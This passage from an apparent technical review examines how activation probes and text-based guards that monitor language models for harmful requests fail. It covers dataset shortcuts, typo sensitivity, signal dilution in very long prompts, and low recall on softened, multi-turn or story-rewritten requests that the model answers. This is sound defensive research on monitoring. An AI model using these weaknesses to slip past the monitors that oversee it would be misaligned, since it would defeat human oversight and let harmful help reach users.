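Suppose a latent fires on text laid out like an email, with a subject line and a body. LLMail has this layout and is all malicious, while Enron is all harmless. With both in training, the latent might get a weight of +1.0. Without LLMail, most of the remaining emails might be harmless, and the weight might become −0.4. The ratio of the second weight to the first is −0.4, and this is the latent's retention if no other dataset gives a lower ratio. On a malicious email where the latent fires at strength 2, it adds 2.0 to the full probe's score but subtracts 0.8 from the score of the probe that never saw LLMail, so the email format counts as evidence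 that the attack is harmless. Such sign changes affected 21 of the 200 most heavily weighted latents on Llama-3.1-8B.

Fomin calls a latent a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the top 50 latents on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 of the top 50 on Gemma-3-27B (44%) are shortcuts. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B falls to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B fire at least 1.5 times as often on malicious text as on harmless text, so a developer who checked only these firing rates would probably accept them.

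Setting all 14 of these shortcut latents to zero lowered the mean AUROC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, presumably because other latents carry much the same information. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

This redundancy may also help explain why seven remedies failed. Fomin tried three ways of weighting datasets or attack types differently in training, balanced the two classes within each dataset, and trained a network so that a second classifier could not identify a prompt's source. The other two remedies were setting Gemma's 22 shortcut latents to zero and removing from Llama's activations the 16 directions that best identify the dataset. The remedies' overall effects on withheld datasets ranged from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 1.75.

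Removing the 16 directions that identify a dataset gave the worst result. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent, while removing 16 random directions barely changed it. The dataset directions seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so removing them also removes some of the information needed to detect attacks.

### Sentence patterns and trigger words

Withheld datasets differ from the training data in many ways, so a low score does not show what a probe has learned. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate what probes learn. They trained classifiers on the last token's activations in seven models, using one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time. Accuracy on new prompts from the same two datasets was at least 98.8%.

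On unseen datasets, the classifiers missed most harmful requests. Those trained on BeaverTails caught 10.5% to 30.5% of HarmBench and 12.1% to 43.4% of AdvBench. Those trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught at most 7.5% of HarmBench and 15.2% of AdvBench, and on Gemma-3-27B they caught 0.0% and 1.2%. One likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench and Alpaca, the harmless training set, consist largely of commands. A classifier can separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca by grammar alone, and would then classify AdvBench as harmless. Training on a single pair of datasets makes this error especially easy, so a developer with broader data should expect higher recall.

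Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, accuracy on the ones derived from AdvBench and HarmBench rose to between 83% and 100%, so sentence structure had caused most of the false alarms. The classifiers also reacted to vocabulary, flagging 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

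These controlled tests measure false alarms. The probes could also miss harmful requests that lack the familiar structure or vocabulary. The low recall on HarmBench and AdvBench is consistent with this, although those datasets also differ from the training data in other ways. In ordinary use, the probes may miss people who ask for something harmful in their own words.

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn surface patterns rather than harmfulness. Their evidence supports this for probes trained on data that does not penalise reliance on surface patterns. The activations may still contain a better signal of harmfulness, because nothing in that training data would have forced the probes to use it.

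### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) collects 450 pairs of requests, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic and in similar form. For example, a security analyst might ask how a piece of malware spreads in order to contain it, while a criminal might ask for help spreading it. Language models wrote the candidates, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair. The main test set has 70 pairs.

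Schwarz fitted the main probes on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, using the same mean-difference method as Llorente-Saguer. The threshold was set on other AdvBench requests to catch about 95% of them. Across the five models, the AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 on a broad test of further AdvBench requests and harmless XSTest prompts, but between 0.701 and 0.860 on the 70 pairs.

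The probes still scored the harmful request above its harmless twin in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model. But a monitor has to use one threshold for all topics. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 12 and 11 in one pair, and 9 and 8 in another. Any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also flags the harmless one that scored 11.

Schwarz also trained three other types of classifier on the same data, and applied every threshold to the pairs unchanged.

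| Probe, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca | Harmful requests caught | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Logistic regression, support-vector machine or small neural network | 20–67% | 0–21% |

The mean-difference probes block people who have a legitimate reason to ask about a dangerous topic. The other probes let most of these people through but miss between a third and four fifths of the harmful requests. A developer would have had no warning of either failure, because all the probes caught at least 92% of new AdvBench requests and flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The false-positive rate on XSTest varies widely between probes, since Wang and colleagues' classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts. Schwarz's test cannot measure recall at a 1% FPR, because it has only 70 harmless requests and a single false alarm gives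 an FPR of 1.4%.

When Schwarz trained classifiers on some of the pairs and tested them on others, the AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995 on the three models tried. The activations therefore contain information that separates the twins, which classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had not learned to use. However, a classifier that only counts words reached 0.955 with the same training, so part of the improvement may come from wording patterns in the pairs.

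The labels are mostly one person's judgement. A language model later labelled all 900 requests separately and matched 94.2% of the original labels. Leaving out the disputed pairs hardly changed the results.

### Ordinary typing errors

A subgroup can also differ from the training data only in its typing errors. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested a linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B that had been trained on 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. They added about three small errors to each test prompt, mostly near the end: a letter swapped for one on a neighbouring key in the last word and in an earlier one, a full stop in place of a question mark, a missing or extra full stop, or a misplaced capital.

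On mistyped prompts, the probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so it missed more than five times as many malicious prompts. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The 85.4% figure uses a threshold reset for the mistyped prompts to keep the FPR at 1%. With the original threshold, some of the loss would appear as false positives, because the typing errors also raised the scores of some harmless prompts.

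The model itself could mostly still interpret the mistyped prompts. It refused a request for a phishing email to steal bank "vredentials" in exactly the words it had used for the correctly spelled version. In a wider check across three models, a language model used as a judge rated 94.6% of responses to mistyped prompts as showing the same understanding of the request.

This probe reads the last token of the message, so a typo in the last word has its full effect. At the mistyped token, the activation vector turned by 43° to 56° on average, whereas the vectors of two unrelated prompts differed by about 35° at the token where the probe reads. Ten tokens later, less than 15% of the disturbance remained, so an error early in a long message hardly affects the score. Most malicious prompts kept nearly the same score, but the scores of the worst-affected 5% fell by about 0.5 or more on a scale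 from 0 to 1.

Probes that combine all the tokens lost at most 0.5 points of recall. But when the researchers put an error in every second word, two designs that give more weight to the most relevant tokens lost about 4 points, and one that averages over all tokens lost 17. Errors this dense also sometimes led the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, which a later section covers.

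Training on mistyped prompts brought the linear probe back to 93.8%. Adding about 30 tokens of neutral text after the user's message worked better. The probe reads the activations at the end of the added text, where the effect of the typos has faded, and the system discards that text before the model answers. The probe retrained at this position had a recall of 99.3% on clean prompts and 98.7% on mistyped ones.

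The added text also helped on new sources, but much less. On seven withheld datasets with both kinds of prompt, average recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 38.9% to 47.2%, even though the researchers reset the threshold for each dataset.

### Asking the model to classify the prompt first

Appending neutral text only moves the point where the probe reads activations away from the user's last words. Tillman and Mossing had found that appending a relevant question improves a probe, and David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested a version of this on datasets withheld from training. They appended a 29-token instruction telling the model to begin its response by stating whether the input is malicious or benign, and trained the probe on the activations at the instruction's last token. The system discards the instruction before the model writes its answer, so the user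 sees no difference.

The tests used three models and 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts. The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate on withheld datasets, without and with the instruction.

| Withheld dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 77.7% → 94.4% | 60.8% → 77.3% | 21.0% → 83.7% |
| HarmBench | 24.2% → 44.8% | 31.0% → 47.2% | 16.8% → 62.0% |
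| WildJailbreak (jailbreaks) | 18.0% → 42.7% | 12.4% → 19.3% | 7.8% → 35.3% |
| Deepset (prompt injections) | 5.9% → 30.5% | 8.4% → 4.4% | 11.8% → 21.7% |
| Mosscap | 4.9% → 31.6% | 14.9% → 0.5% | 2.2% → 3.8% |
| Mean of all nine | 30.9% → 50.5% | 30.2% → 34.7% | 17.8% → 42.0% |

The average gain is 19.6 points on Llama, 4.5 on Qwen and 24.2 on Gemma. The gains on Llama and Gemma are large for such a simple change, but the probes still miss about half or more of the malicious prompts on average. On Qwen, the instruction reduced the probe's already low recall on Mosscap to nearly zero. The AUROC was still 0.90, so a developer who looked only at AUROC or average recall would not notice that the monitor now misses 199 of every 200 password attacks.

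David and Fomin also replaced the class names with the meaningless labels A and B. On Llama and Gemma, this improved the AUROC about as much as the real names did. But on Llama, compared with adding no text, A and B lowered recall at a 1% FPR by 8.4 points, while the real names raised it by 19.6 points. They treat the exact size of such differences with caution because recall at one strict threshold varies a lot, but the real names did better than A and B on all nine datasets for both models.

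It is only partly clear why the instruction helps. On Gemma, the direction that separates malicious from harmless prompts differed greatly between datasets, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. Adding the instruction raised the average to 0.90, so a probe trained on some datasets could work on another. On Llama, the directions transferred well even without the instruction, but adding it still raised recall, so greater similarity between directions cannot be the whole reason. The tests used only single chat messages, not long documents or records of tool use.

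Fomin co-wrote this study and the one on typing errors, and all three studies draw on many of the same datasets, so they do not independently confirm one another. Schwarz and, separately, Wang and colleagues reached similar conclusions with different probes and mostly different data.

### More labels, larger models and broader data

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how much collecting more data helps close these gaps. They found that many publicly available safety datasets were unsuitable because the words alone revealed the label and probes did almost perfectly after a few examples. They therefore built six datasets of minimal pairs, each made up of two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. One pair consists of a harmful request about which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes and a harmless version with "stage money" in place of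 "twenty pound". The datasets cover true and false statements, agreement with a user's false claims, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections.

They trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labels and defined error as 1 − AUROC. Two formulas fit the results:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B ÷ (B + D√N)

N is the model's size in billions of parameters and D is the number of labels. E(N) is the lowest error a probe on a model of that size can reach, however many labels it has. With no labels the error is 0.5, the same as guessing, and it falls towards E(N) as D grows. For true and false statements on the Qwen2.5 models, A is 0.15, α is 0.22 and B is 3,400.

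For a model with seven billion parameters, the error floor is 0.15 × 7^(−0.22), or about 0.098. The formula gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.103 with 100,000 and 0.098 with a million, so the last 900,000 labels barely reduce the error. Each doubling of model size lowers the floor by about 14%, but a developer monitoring a particular model can only add labels or change the probe. The other tasks and model families follow the same pattern with different constants.

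The formulas predict AUROC, which does not determine recall at a 1% FPR. If the scores in both classes followed bell curves of equal width, the seven-billion-parameter model's best AUROC of 0.902 would correspond to a recall of roughly 31% at a 1% FPR. The 0.944 reached by the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, would correspond to roughly 47%. Real scores may not have this shape, but these estimates show how a probe close to the best achievable for its model could still miss more than half of the malicious prompts at a strict threshold.

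The formulas also don't predict performance on data from a new source. For harmful requests, Wu and Wei tested on new pairs made the same way as the training pairs, so the results resemble cross-validation more than leave-one-dataset-out testing. Larger models have shown no clear advantage on withheld datasets. Fomin found an AUROC of 0.910 on Llama-3.3-70B and 0.912 on the 8-billion-parameter model. The classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained on BeaverTails caught 13.0% of HarmBench on the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 29.0% on the smaller one.

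Adding more sources does not reliably solve the problem either. David and colleagues used 29 datasets, yet recall fell from 97.4% in cross-validation to 38.9% on withheld datasets. The kinds of requests that the data contrasts may matter more than the number of sources. Schwarz fitted probes on a separate collection of about 3,000 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. On the 70 pairs, these probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones, a much better balance than the probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca achieved. Schwarz also used a different fitting method for these probes, so the data may not explain all of the improvement. On three further sets of pairs, their recall ranged from 56% to 91%.

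Labelled examples from the new source improve a probe most dependably, and a few dozen were enough to help the high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues. But a developer can collect them only for sources already known to matter. For other sources, the developer can estimate how the probe will do by withholding each known dataset in turn before release, as a later section describes.

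## Google's cyber-misuse probes on very long prompts

A prompt can also differ from a probe's training data by being much longer. Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem while building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes were for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts about a million tokens at once. Two standard designs caught 86% and 90% of these requests in short prompts, but only 1% and 12% when the prompt also contained a very large amount of code.

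### The training and test prompts

The probes read the user's prompt, not the model's answer. Their task is hard because attackers ask questions similar to those of people who defend computer systems, and both kinds resemble ordinary programming questions. The training data included 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and only 41 attacks that develop over several turns.

A separate validation set of short attacks and ordinary harmless prompts served two purposes. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting weights and used this set to pick the best result and its threshold. They then tested the probes on nine other sets:

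- The four harmless sets contain ordinary programming prompts, very long programming prompts, security questions, and conversations about security.
- The five attack sets contain short attacks, very long ones, attacks over several turns, short attacks altered by known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

The researchers made each long prompt by taking a short request, asking Gemini to recall public code repositories on related subjects, and adding code from them until the prompt was close to the model's limit. The long harmless prompts average over 900,000 tokens, and the short attacks have fewer than 10,000. In the long attacks, the harmful request comes at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The published results combine these three positions. They also give no separate figures for intermediate lengths, so they do not show at what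 length the probes begin to fail.

The training and validation sets contained no long prompts because the activations for long prompts take up so much memory. If each token's activation vector has 5,000 two-byte numbers, a 1,000-token prompt needs 10 megabytes and a 900,000-token prompt needs 9 gigabytes. Training is simplest when all the activations fit in the processors' memory together, which is impossible with many prompts of that size.

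### How the average error hides the misses

The linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, missed 9.98% and 87.88%. The rates for long attacks match 229 and 203 misses out of 231, so the linear probe apparently caught two. (The paper lists 1,718 long attacks for testing, but the researchers removed many long prompts because the training data contained the same requests.)

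Both probes flag hardly any long prompts at all, so their low false-alarm rates can be mistaken for excellent performance. The linear probe flagged 0.5% of the long harmless prompts, and the attention probe flagged none.

The summary figure also gives little weight to missed long attacks. Kramár and colleagues combine the nine error rates into a weighted average, which they call the test error. The stated weights, which total 129, are 50 for each of the two sets of ordinary harmless prompts, 2 for each of the two harmless sets about security, and 5 for each of the five attack sets. Missing every long attack therefore adds only 5 ÷ 129, or 3.9 percentage points, to a probe's test error.

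The published test errors are 6.18% for the linear probe and 3.53% for the attention probe. These figures match a weight of 2 for attacks, not the stated weight of 5, which would give about 12.3% and 7.3%. With a weight of 2, missing every long attack adds 1.8 percentage points to the test error. A probe that made no other mistakes would therefore have the lowest error in the comparison, below the 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash when the researchers prompted it to classify the texts.

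The test error is a poor guide to coverage because it weights false alarms heavily, though that weighting makes sense for choosing a threshold. The attention probe has a lower test error than a probe that caught every long attack but flagged 6.53% of long harmless prompts. The average also hides gaps unrelated to length. An early design from an automated search had a test error of 2.87% but missed 42.28% of the attacks altered by known jailbreaks.

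### Why averaging loses a short request in a long prompt

Suppose a probe flags a prompt if its average token score is above zero. A harmful request has 50 tokens that score +4 each, and harmless tokens score −1. With 50 harmless tokens around it, the average is

(50 × 4 − 50 × 1) ÷ 100 = +1.5

and the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is

(50 × 4 − 899,950 × 1) ÷ 900,000 = −0.9997

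which is practically the score of a prompt with nothing harmful in it. The probe has recognised each of the 50 tokens just as well as before, but its final score no longer reflects them. With these numbers, 200 harmless tokens are enough to bring the average down to zero. *Speculative Probing* (2026), which compares its own monitors with one of Google's designs, calls this problem signal dilution.

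An attention probe resists dilution for longer. In Google's version, a small neural network first turns each activation vector x into a shorter vector y. The probe then has several heads, each with two learned vectors, q and v. The product v · y is a token's score, and q · y determines how much that score counts:

score = sum over heads of [ Σ exp(q · y) × (v · y) ] ÷ [ Σ exp(q · y) ]

The sums marked Σ run over all tokens. Dividing by the total weight makes each head's result a weighted average.

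If a single head gives each harmful token 150 times the weight of a harmless one, the score for the 100-token prompt is now almost +4. But in the 900,000-token prompt, the 50 harmful tokens have a total weight of 7,500, compared with 899,950 for the harmless ones, so they receive less than 1% of the attention and the score is −0.96. The probe begins to miss the request at about 30,000 harmless tokens. To catch it among 900,000, the probe would have to give harmful tokens about 4,500 times as much weight as harmless ones, and training on short prompts does little to produce such a large difference.

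One comparison suggests that dilution is the main cause of the misses, although the surrounding code might also change the activations of the harmful request itself. Kramár and colleagues tested a design from Cunningham and colleagues that still trains a linear probe by averaging over all tokens and changes only how the token scores are combined when the probe is used. This probe missed 1.73% of long attacks, compared with 99.13% for the ordinary version, so the token scores must still contain a signal. The comparison overstates how good that signal is, because the altered probe also flags many long harmless prompts.

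Attention weighting can also do worse than plain averaging. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on language models' answers, with labels from safety datasets such as BeaverTails. The attention probe was consistently worse, and when the researchers trained it on one model and used it on another, it did worst on long answers. Balancing the harmful and harmless training examples reduced this difference but did not remove it.

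### Why taking the maximum causes false alarms

An obvious remedy for dilution is to use the highest token score instead of the average. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe does this separately in each head:

score = sum over heads of the highest v · y on any token

In the example above, with one head, the score is +4 whether the prompt has 100 tokens or 900,000. Kramár and colleagues introduce MultiMax as a fix for the false alarms that attention probes raise on long prompts. In their main results, however, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts and missed most of the attacks, so MultiMax fixed the misses instead.

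The drawback is that every additional token, like every repeated check in Gao's calculation, is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n tokens does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If each token in a harmless prompt independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to flag the prompt, the probe would flag 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts and about 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts. Keeping the false positive rate at 1% for the longer prompts would require a chance per token of about one in 90 million. But tokens are not independent, since a repository of security tools may contain thousands of suspicious tokens and a repository of recipes none. High scores therefore cluster in fewer prompts, and the probe flags a smaller share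 of prompts than this calculation gives for the same chance per token.

The measured false positive rates vary widely. The table also includes the rolling-window probe and the AlphaEvolve probe, which the next part explains.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
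| Linear, highest running average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 1.01% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Rolling window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| AlphaEvolve | 9.74% | 4.76% | 0.1% | 1.72% |

If each token independently had the same chance of triggering a false alarm, false positive rates of 7.76% and 82.14% would correspond to chances of about one in 11 million and one in 520,000 per token. The probe that flags 82.14% of long harmless prompts also catches every long attack, but it barely distinguishes the two. It flagged only 1.12% of ordinary short requests, so a developer who tested it only on short prompts would not have expected the false alarms. Short tests also failed to reveal the averaging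 probe's misses.

Light smoothing gives little protection against false alarms in the linear probe with the running average, a design from Cunningham and colleagues. At each token, the probe averages the new score with the previous running average, then uses the highest value reached anywhere in the prompt. A single token that scores +4 after a long run of −1 brings the running average to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = +1.5, which is enough for an alarm. This probe flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts and 75.41% of the harmless conversations about security.

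Taking the maximum token score can be the best choice at ordinary lengths. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tests ways of combining token scores to detect false statements in models' answers to factual questions. The maximum had the best mean AUROC in all six comparisons, in which answers averaged 188 to 983 tokens. This fits the calculation above, in which 1,000 tokens add very few false alarms.

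### Averaging over a few tokens at a time

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments combines the two approaches. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and then uses the highest average. For a window that ends at token t,

window score = [ Σ exp(q · y) × (v · y) ] ÷ [ Σ exp(q · y) ], summed over tokens t − 9 to t

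and the score of the prompt is the highest window score. The idea of taking the highest average over short windows comes from McKenzie and colleagues, and the Google team added attention weights and ten heads.

A harmful request of 50 tokens completely fills some of the windows, so it scores +4 at any prompt length. If all tokens have equal weight, a window with one stray token at +4 and nine at −1 scores (4 − 9) ÷ 10 = −0.5, and the probe doesn't flag it. But if the stray token has 150 times the weight of its neighbours, the window scores +3.7. The window therefore helps against isolated high scores only if those tokens don't have much more attention weight than their neighbours.

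The rolling-window probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts. A variant that was trained with the same windows but used the single highest token score at inference missed 1.73% and flagged 1.85%. The variant had a slightly lower test error, 2.50% against 2.64%, but the researchers preferred the rolling-window probe because the variant's results were much less certain.

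AlphaEvolve produced another good design. In this Google system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and the versions that score best are kept. Starting from an attention probe, the search tried about 2,500 designs and ended with ones that resemble MultiMax. The final design uses both the highest and the lowest value over all tokens and learns how much weight to give each feature. It missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts. Its training data contained only short prompts, but the search scored designs partly on long ones, so this result is weaker evidence that a probe can learn from short prompts alone. The rolling-window design did not come from this search.

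The results for both probes depend heavily on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. The original weight leads to a higher threshold, at which the rolling-window probe missed 9.96% of long attacks and the AlphaEvolve probe missed 30.30%. The higher threshold reduced false alarms on long prompts to 0.37% and 0.25%, respectively.

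When the researchers resampled their 100 training runs, the rolling-window probe had a lower test error than the averaging linear probe every time, so the improvement is not due to the random starting weights. The rolling-window probe beat the AlphaEvolve probe in only 51% of the resamples, so neither is clearly better.

The ranking was different when Kramár and colleagues trained these designs on Gemma-2-9B, using public datasets about subjects such as ethics and news, and tested them on texts similar to the training texts. The plain attention probe did best, with a median AUROC of 0.983, against 0.979 for the rolling-window probe. Someone relying on this test alone would choose the plain attention probe, even though it missed 88% of long attacks on Gemini.

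Some monitors that read the text also miss more attacks when prompts are long. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones when prompted to classify them. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash did no worse on long attacks, missing 8.58% of short ones and 6.06% of long ones.

### Training on long prompts

A developer can also keep the attention probe and add long prompts to its training data. When Kramár and colleagues did this, the miss rate on long attacks fell from 87.88% to 1.34%, with false alarms on 1.17% of long harmless prompts. An attention probe can therefore handle long prompts, and the original one failed because it had not been trained on any.

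Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations no longer fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to load them in batches and write special software to do it efficiently. A company can afford this for one final probe, but it becomes expensive when comparing designs takes hundreds of training runs. The test error was 2.38%, only slightly better than the AlphaEvolve probe's 2.53%. A developer who already suspects a gap at long lengths can choose either remedy, but will need some long test prompts to confirm that it worked.

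### Attacks that the new probes still miss

The changes that solved most of the length problem helped much less against some other kinds of attack. The table gives miss rates on the three remaining attack sets.

| Monitor | Attacks over several turns | Known jailbreaks | Attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
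| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 29.34% | 3.33% | 35.50% |
| Rolling-window probe | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 32.05% | 11.28% | 27.61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

The rolling-window probe still misses about a quarter of the attacks that develop over several turns. The training data had only 41 such attacks, which often begin with innocent questions. Both the rolling-window probe and the plain attention probe catch nearly all attacks altered by known jailbreaks, so this result isn't evidence that the window helps. The rolling-window probe does hardly better than the attention probe on attacks rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that better designs need to be combined with more varied training data, and that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

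The designs with the fewest misses on these sets tend to raise the most false alarms. The attention probe that switches to MultiMax at inference missed only 2.70% of multi-turn attacks and 3.94% of the stories, but it also flagged 70.49% of harmless conversations about security, so its low miss rates don't show that it can tell harmful conversations from harmless ones.

### Requiring several high-scoring windows

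A monitor that takes a maximum can raise an alarm because of a few technical terms. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, try to prevent this in conversations about chemical and biological weapons, where harmless experts use much the same vocabulary as people with bad intentions. Their probe scores each token and averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens. In training, the score of a whole conversation is the average of its eight highest windows:

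score = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₈) ÷ 8

where the z values are the eight highest window averages. A penalty also discourages uneven scores in harmless conversations, so that the probe learns not to react sharply to single words. He and colleagues do not apply the penalty to harmful conversations, because harmful content can be spread over several separate places and the penalty made detection worse there.

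The eight windows can all come from the same part of the conversation, because neighbouring windows overlap. Each token belongs to up to 16 windows, so a single very high score can raise all eight. The averaging inside each window is the main limit on that token's effect. With the scores used above, one token at +4 and fifteen at −1 average −0.69, and the token would have to score above +15 to bring the average above zero.

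On the biological conversations, the new probe raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes that can also score text as the model writes it. The comparison included Google's rolling-window probe. AUROC rose only from 0.974 to about 0.982, so most of the benefit came at the strict threshold where a deployed monitor would operate. On the more general high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues, the new probe did slightly worse than the best alternative on some models.

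These results don't show that the method would work on Google's longest prompts, which run to about 900,000 tokens. The conversations about weapons average about 3,000. In use, the probe tracks a running average in which each new window counts for a tenth, and a longer prompt gives this average more chances to cross the threshold and raise a false alarm. The smoothing should make false alarms rarer than a plain maximum would, but He et al. did not measure how quickly they increase with prompt length.

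### What Google has disclosed about the deployed probes

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes Google uses against cyber misuse in Gemini, but they do not identify the deployed design or give its threshold, training data or error rates on real traffic. They selected the rolling-window probe for the paper's experiments, and the production probe may differ from it. The production probe may also work with a larger model that checks uncertain cases, an arrangement the paper tests and a later section covers.

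Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the company will continue to deploy mitigations against cyber misuse as a precaution and expects them to reduce the risk substantially. The report's cybersecurity section gives detailed capability results, including that the model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, but it does not mention probes or state how many attacks any monitor misses.

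## Harmful requests that the model answers and the monitor misses

The miss rates in the previous sections count all harmful requests equally, including those the model would refuse. But a miss by the monitor can do harm only if the model answers the request.

Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other 20. A monitor that catches exactly the 80 refused requests has a recall of 80% and prevents no harmful answers. A monitor that catches exactly the 20 answered ones has a recall of 20% and prevents all of them. Catching refused requests can still help a company identify users who keep trying, but the number of harmful answers that get through depends only on the requests the model answers:

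share answered without an alarm = share answered × (1 − recall on answered requests)

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured recall separately on harmful requests that the model refused and those it answered. All seven monitors in the main comparison had lower recall on the answered requests, and two activation probes caught only about a fifth of them.

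### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model write versions of each at three levels of explicitness. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it without softening. All three ask for the same thing, which two language models checked for every request and two people checked for a sample of 100. The two people judged the aim unchanged in 97 and 100 cases respectively, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88 and 83. They often disagreed with the intended order of the direct and blunt versions, so comparisons with the indirect version are the most reliable.

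The model under test, Gemma-4-31B, responded to each version eight times. Karne counted a request as answered if a language model judged that at least one response gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests (1.9%), 71 of the direct ones (11.0%) and 340 of the indirect ones (52.6%). Someone who asks only once would succeed less often, because one compliant response in eight is enough to count. On the other hand, human annotators counted as compliant some responses that the judge had considered too evasive.

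Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when the wording was softened. A softened request might be a milder one that the model is right to answer, so Karne had the answers graded against the original requests. For 297 of the 344 requests (86%), two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Human annotators also rated nearly all of a sample of the answers harmful.

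### Recall on refused and answered requests

Karne trained the two probes on Gemma's activations for 3,000 prompts from a public safety dataset. The linear probe reads the last token of the request, and the attention probe reads the whole input. A third activation monitor, Latent Guard, from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), compares a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless requests. The other four monitors are text guards, which are language models that classify a request from its text alone.

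At its threshold, each monitor flags 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The table gives results for the indirect requests.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
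| Qwen3Guard (text) | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard (text) | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (text) | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |

The two probes have an AUROC above 0.9 because even the harmful requests that the model answers usually score higher than a typical harmless prompt. However, few of these requests score high enough to reach the strict threshold.

A developer who tested only with blunt requests would not see this gap, because the attention probe catches 99% of them. The number of harmful requests that Gemma answers and the probe misses equals the number Gemma answers multiplied by the probe's miss rate on those requests.

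| Wording | Recall on all requests | Recall on answered requests | Answered and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 99% | 75% | 3 of 647 (0.5%) |
| Direct | 94% | 68% | 23 of 647 (3.6%) |
| Indirect | 45% | 22% | about 265 of 647 (41%) |

Softer wording therefore does double damage, because the model answers more requests and the probe catches fewer of them.

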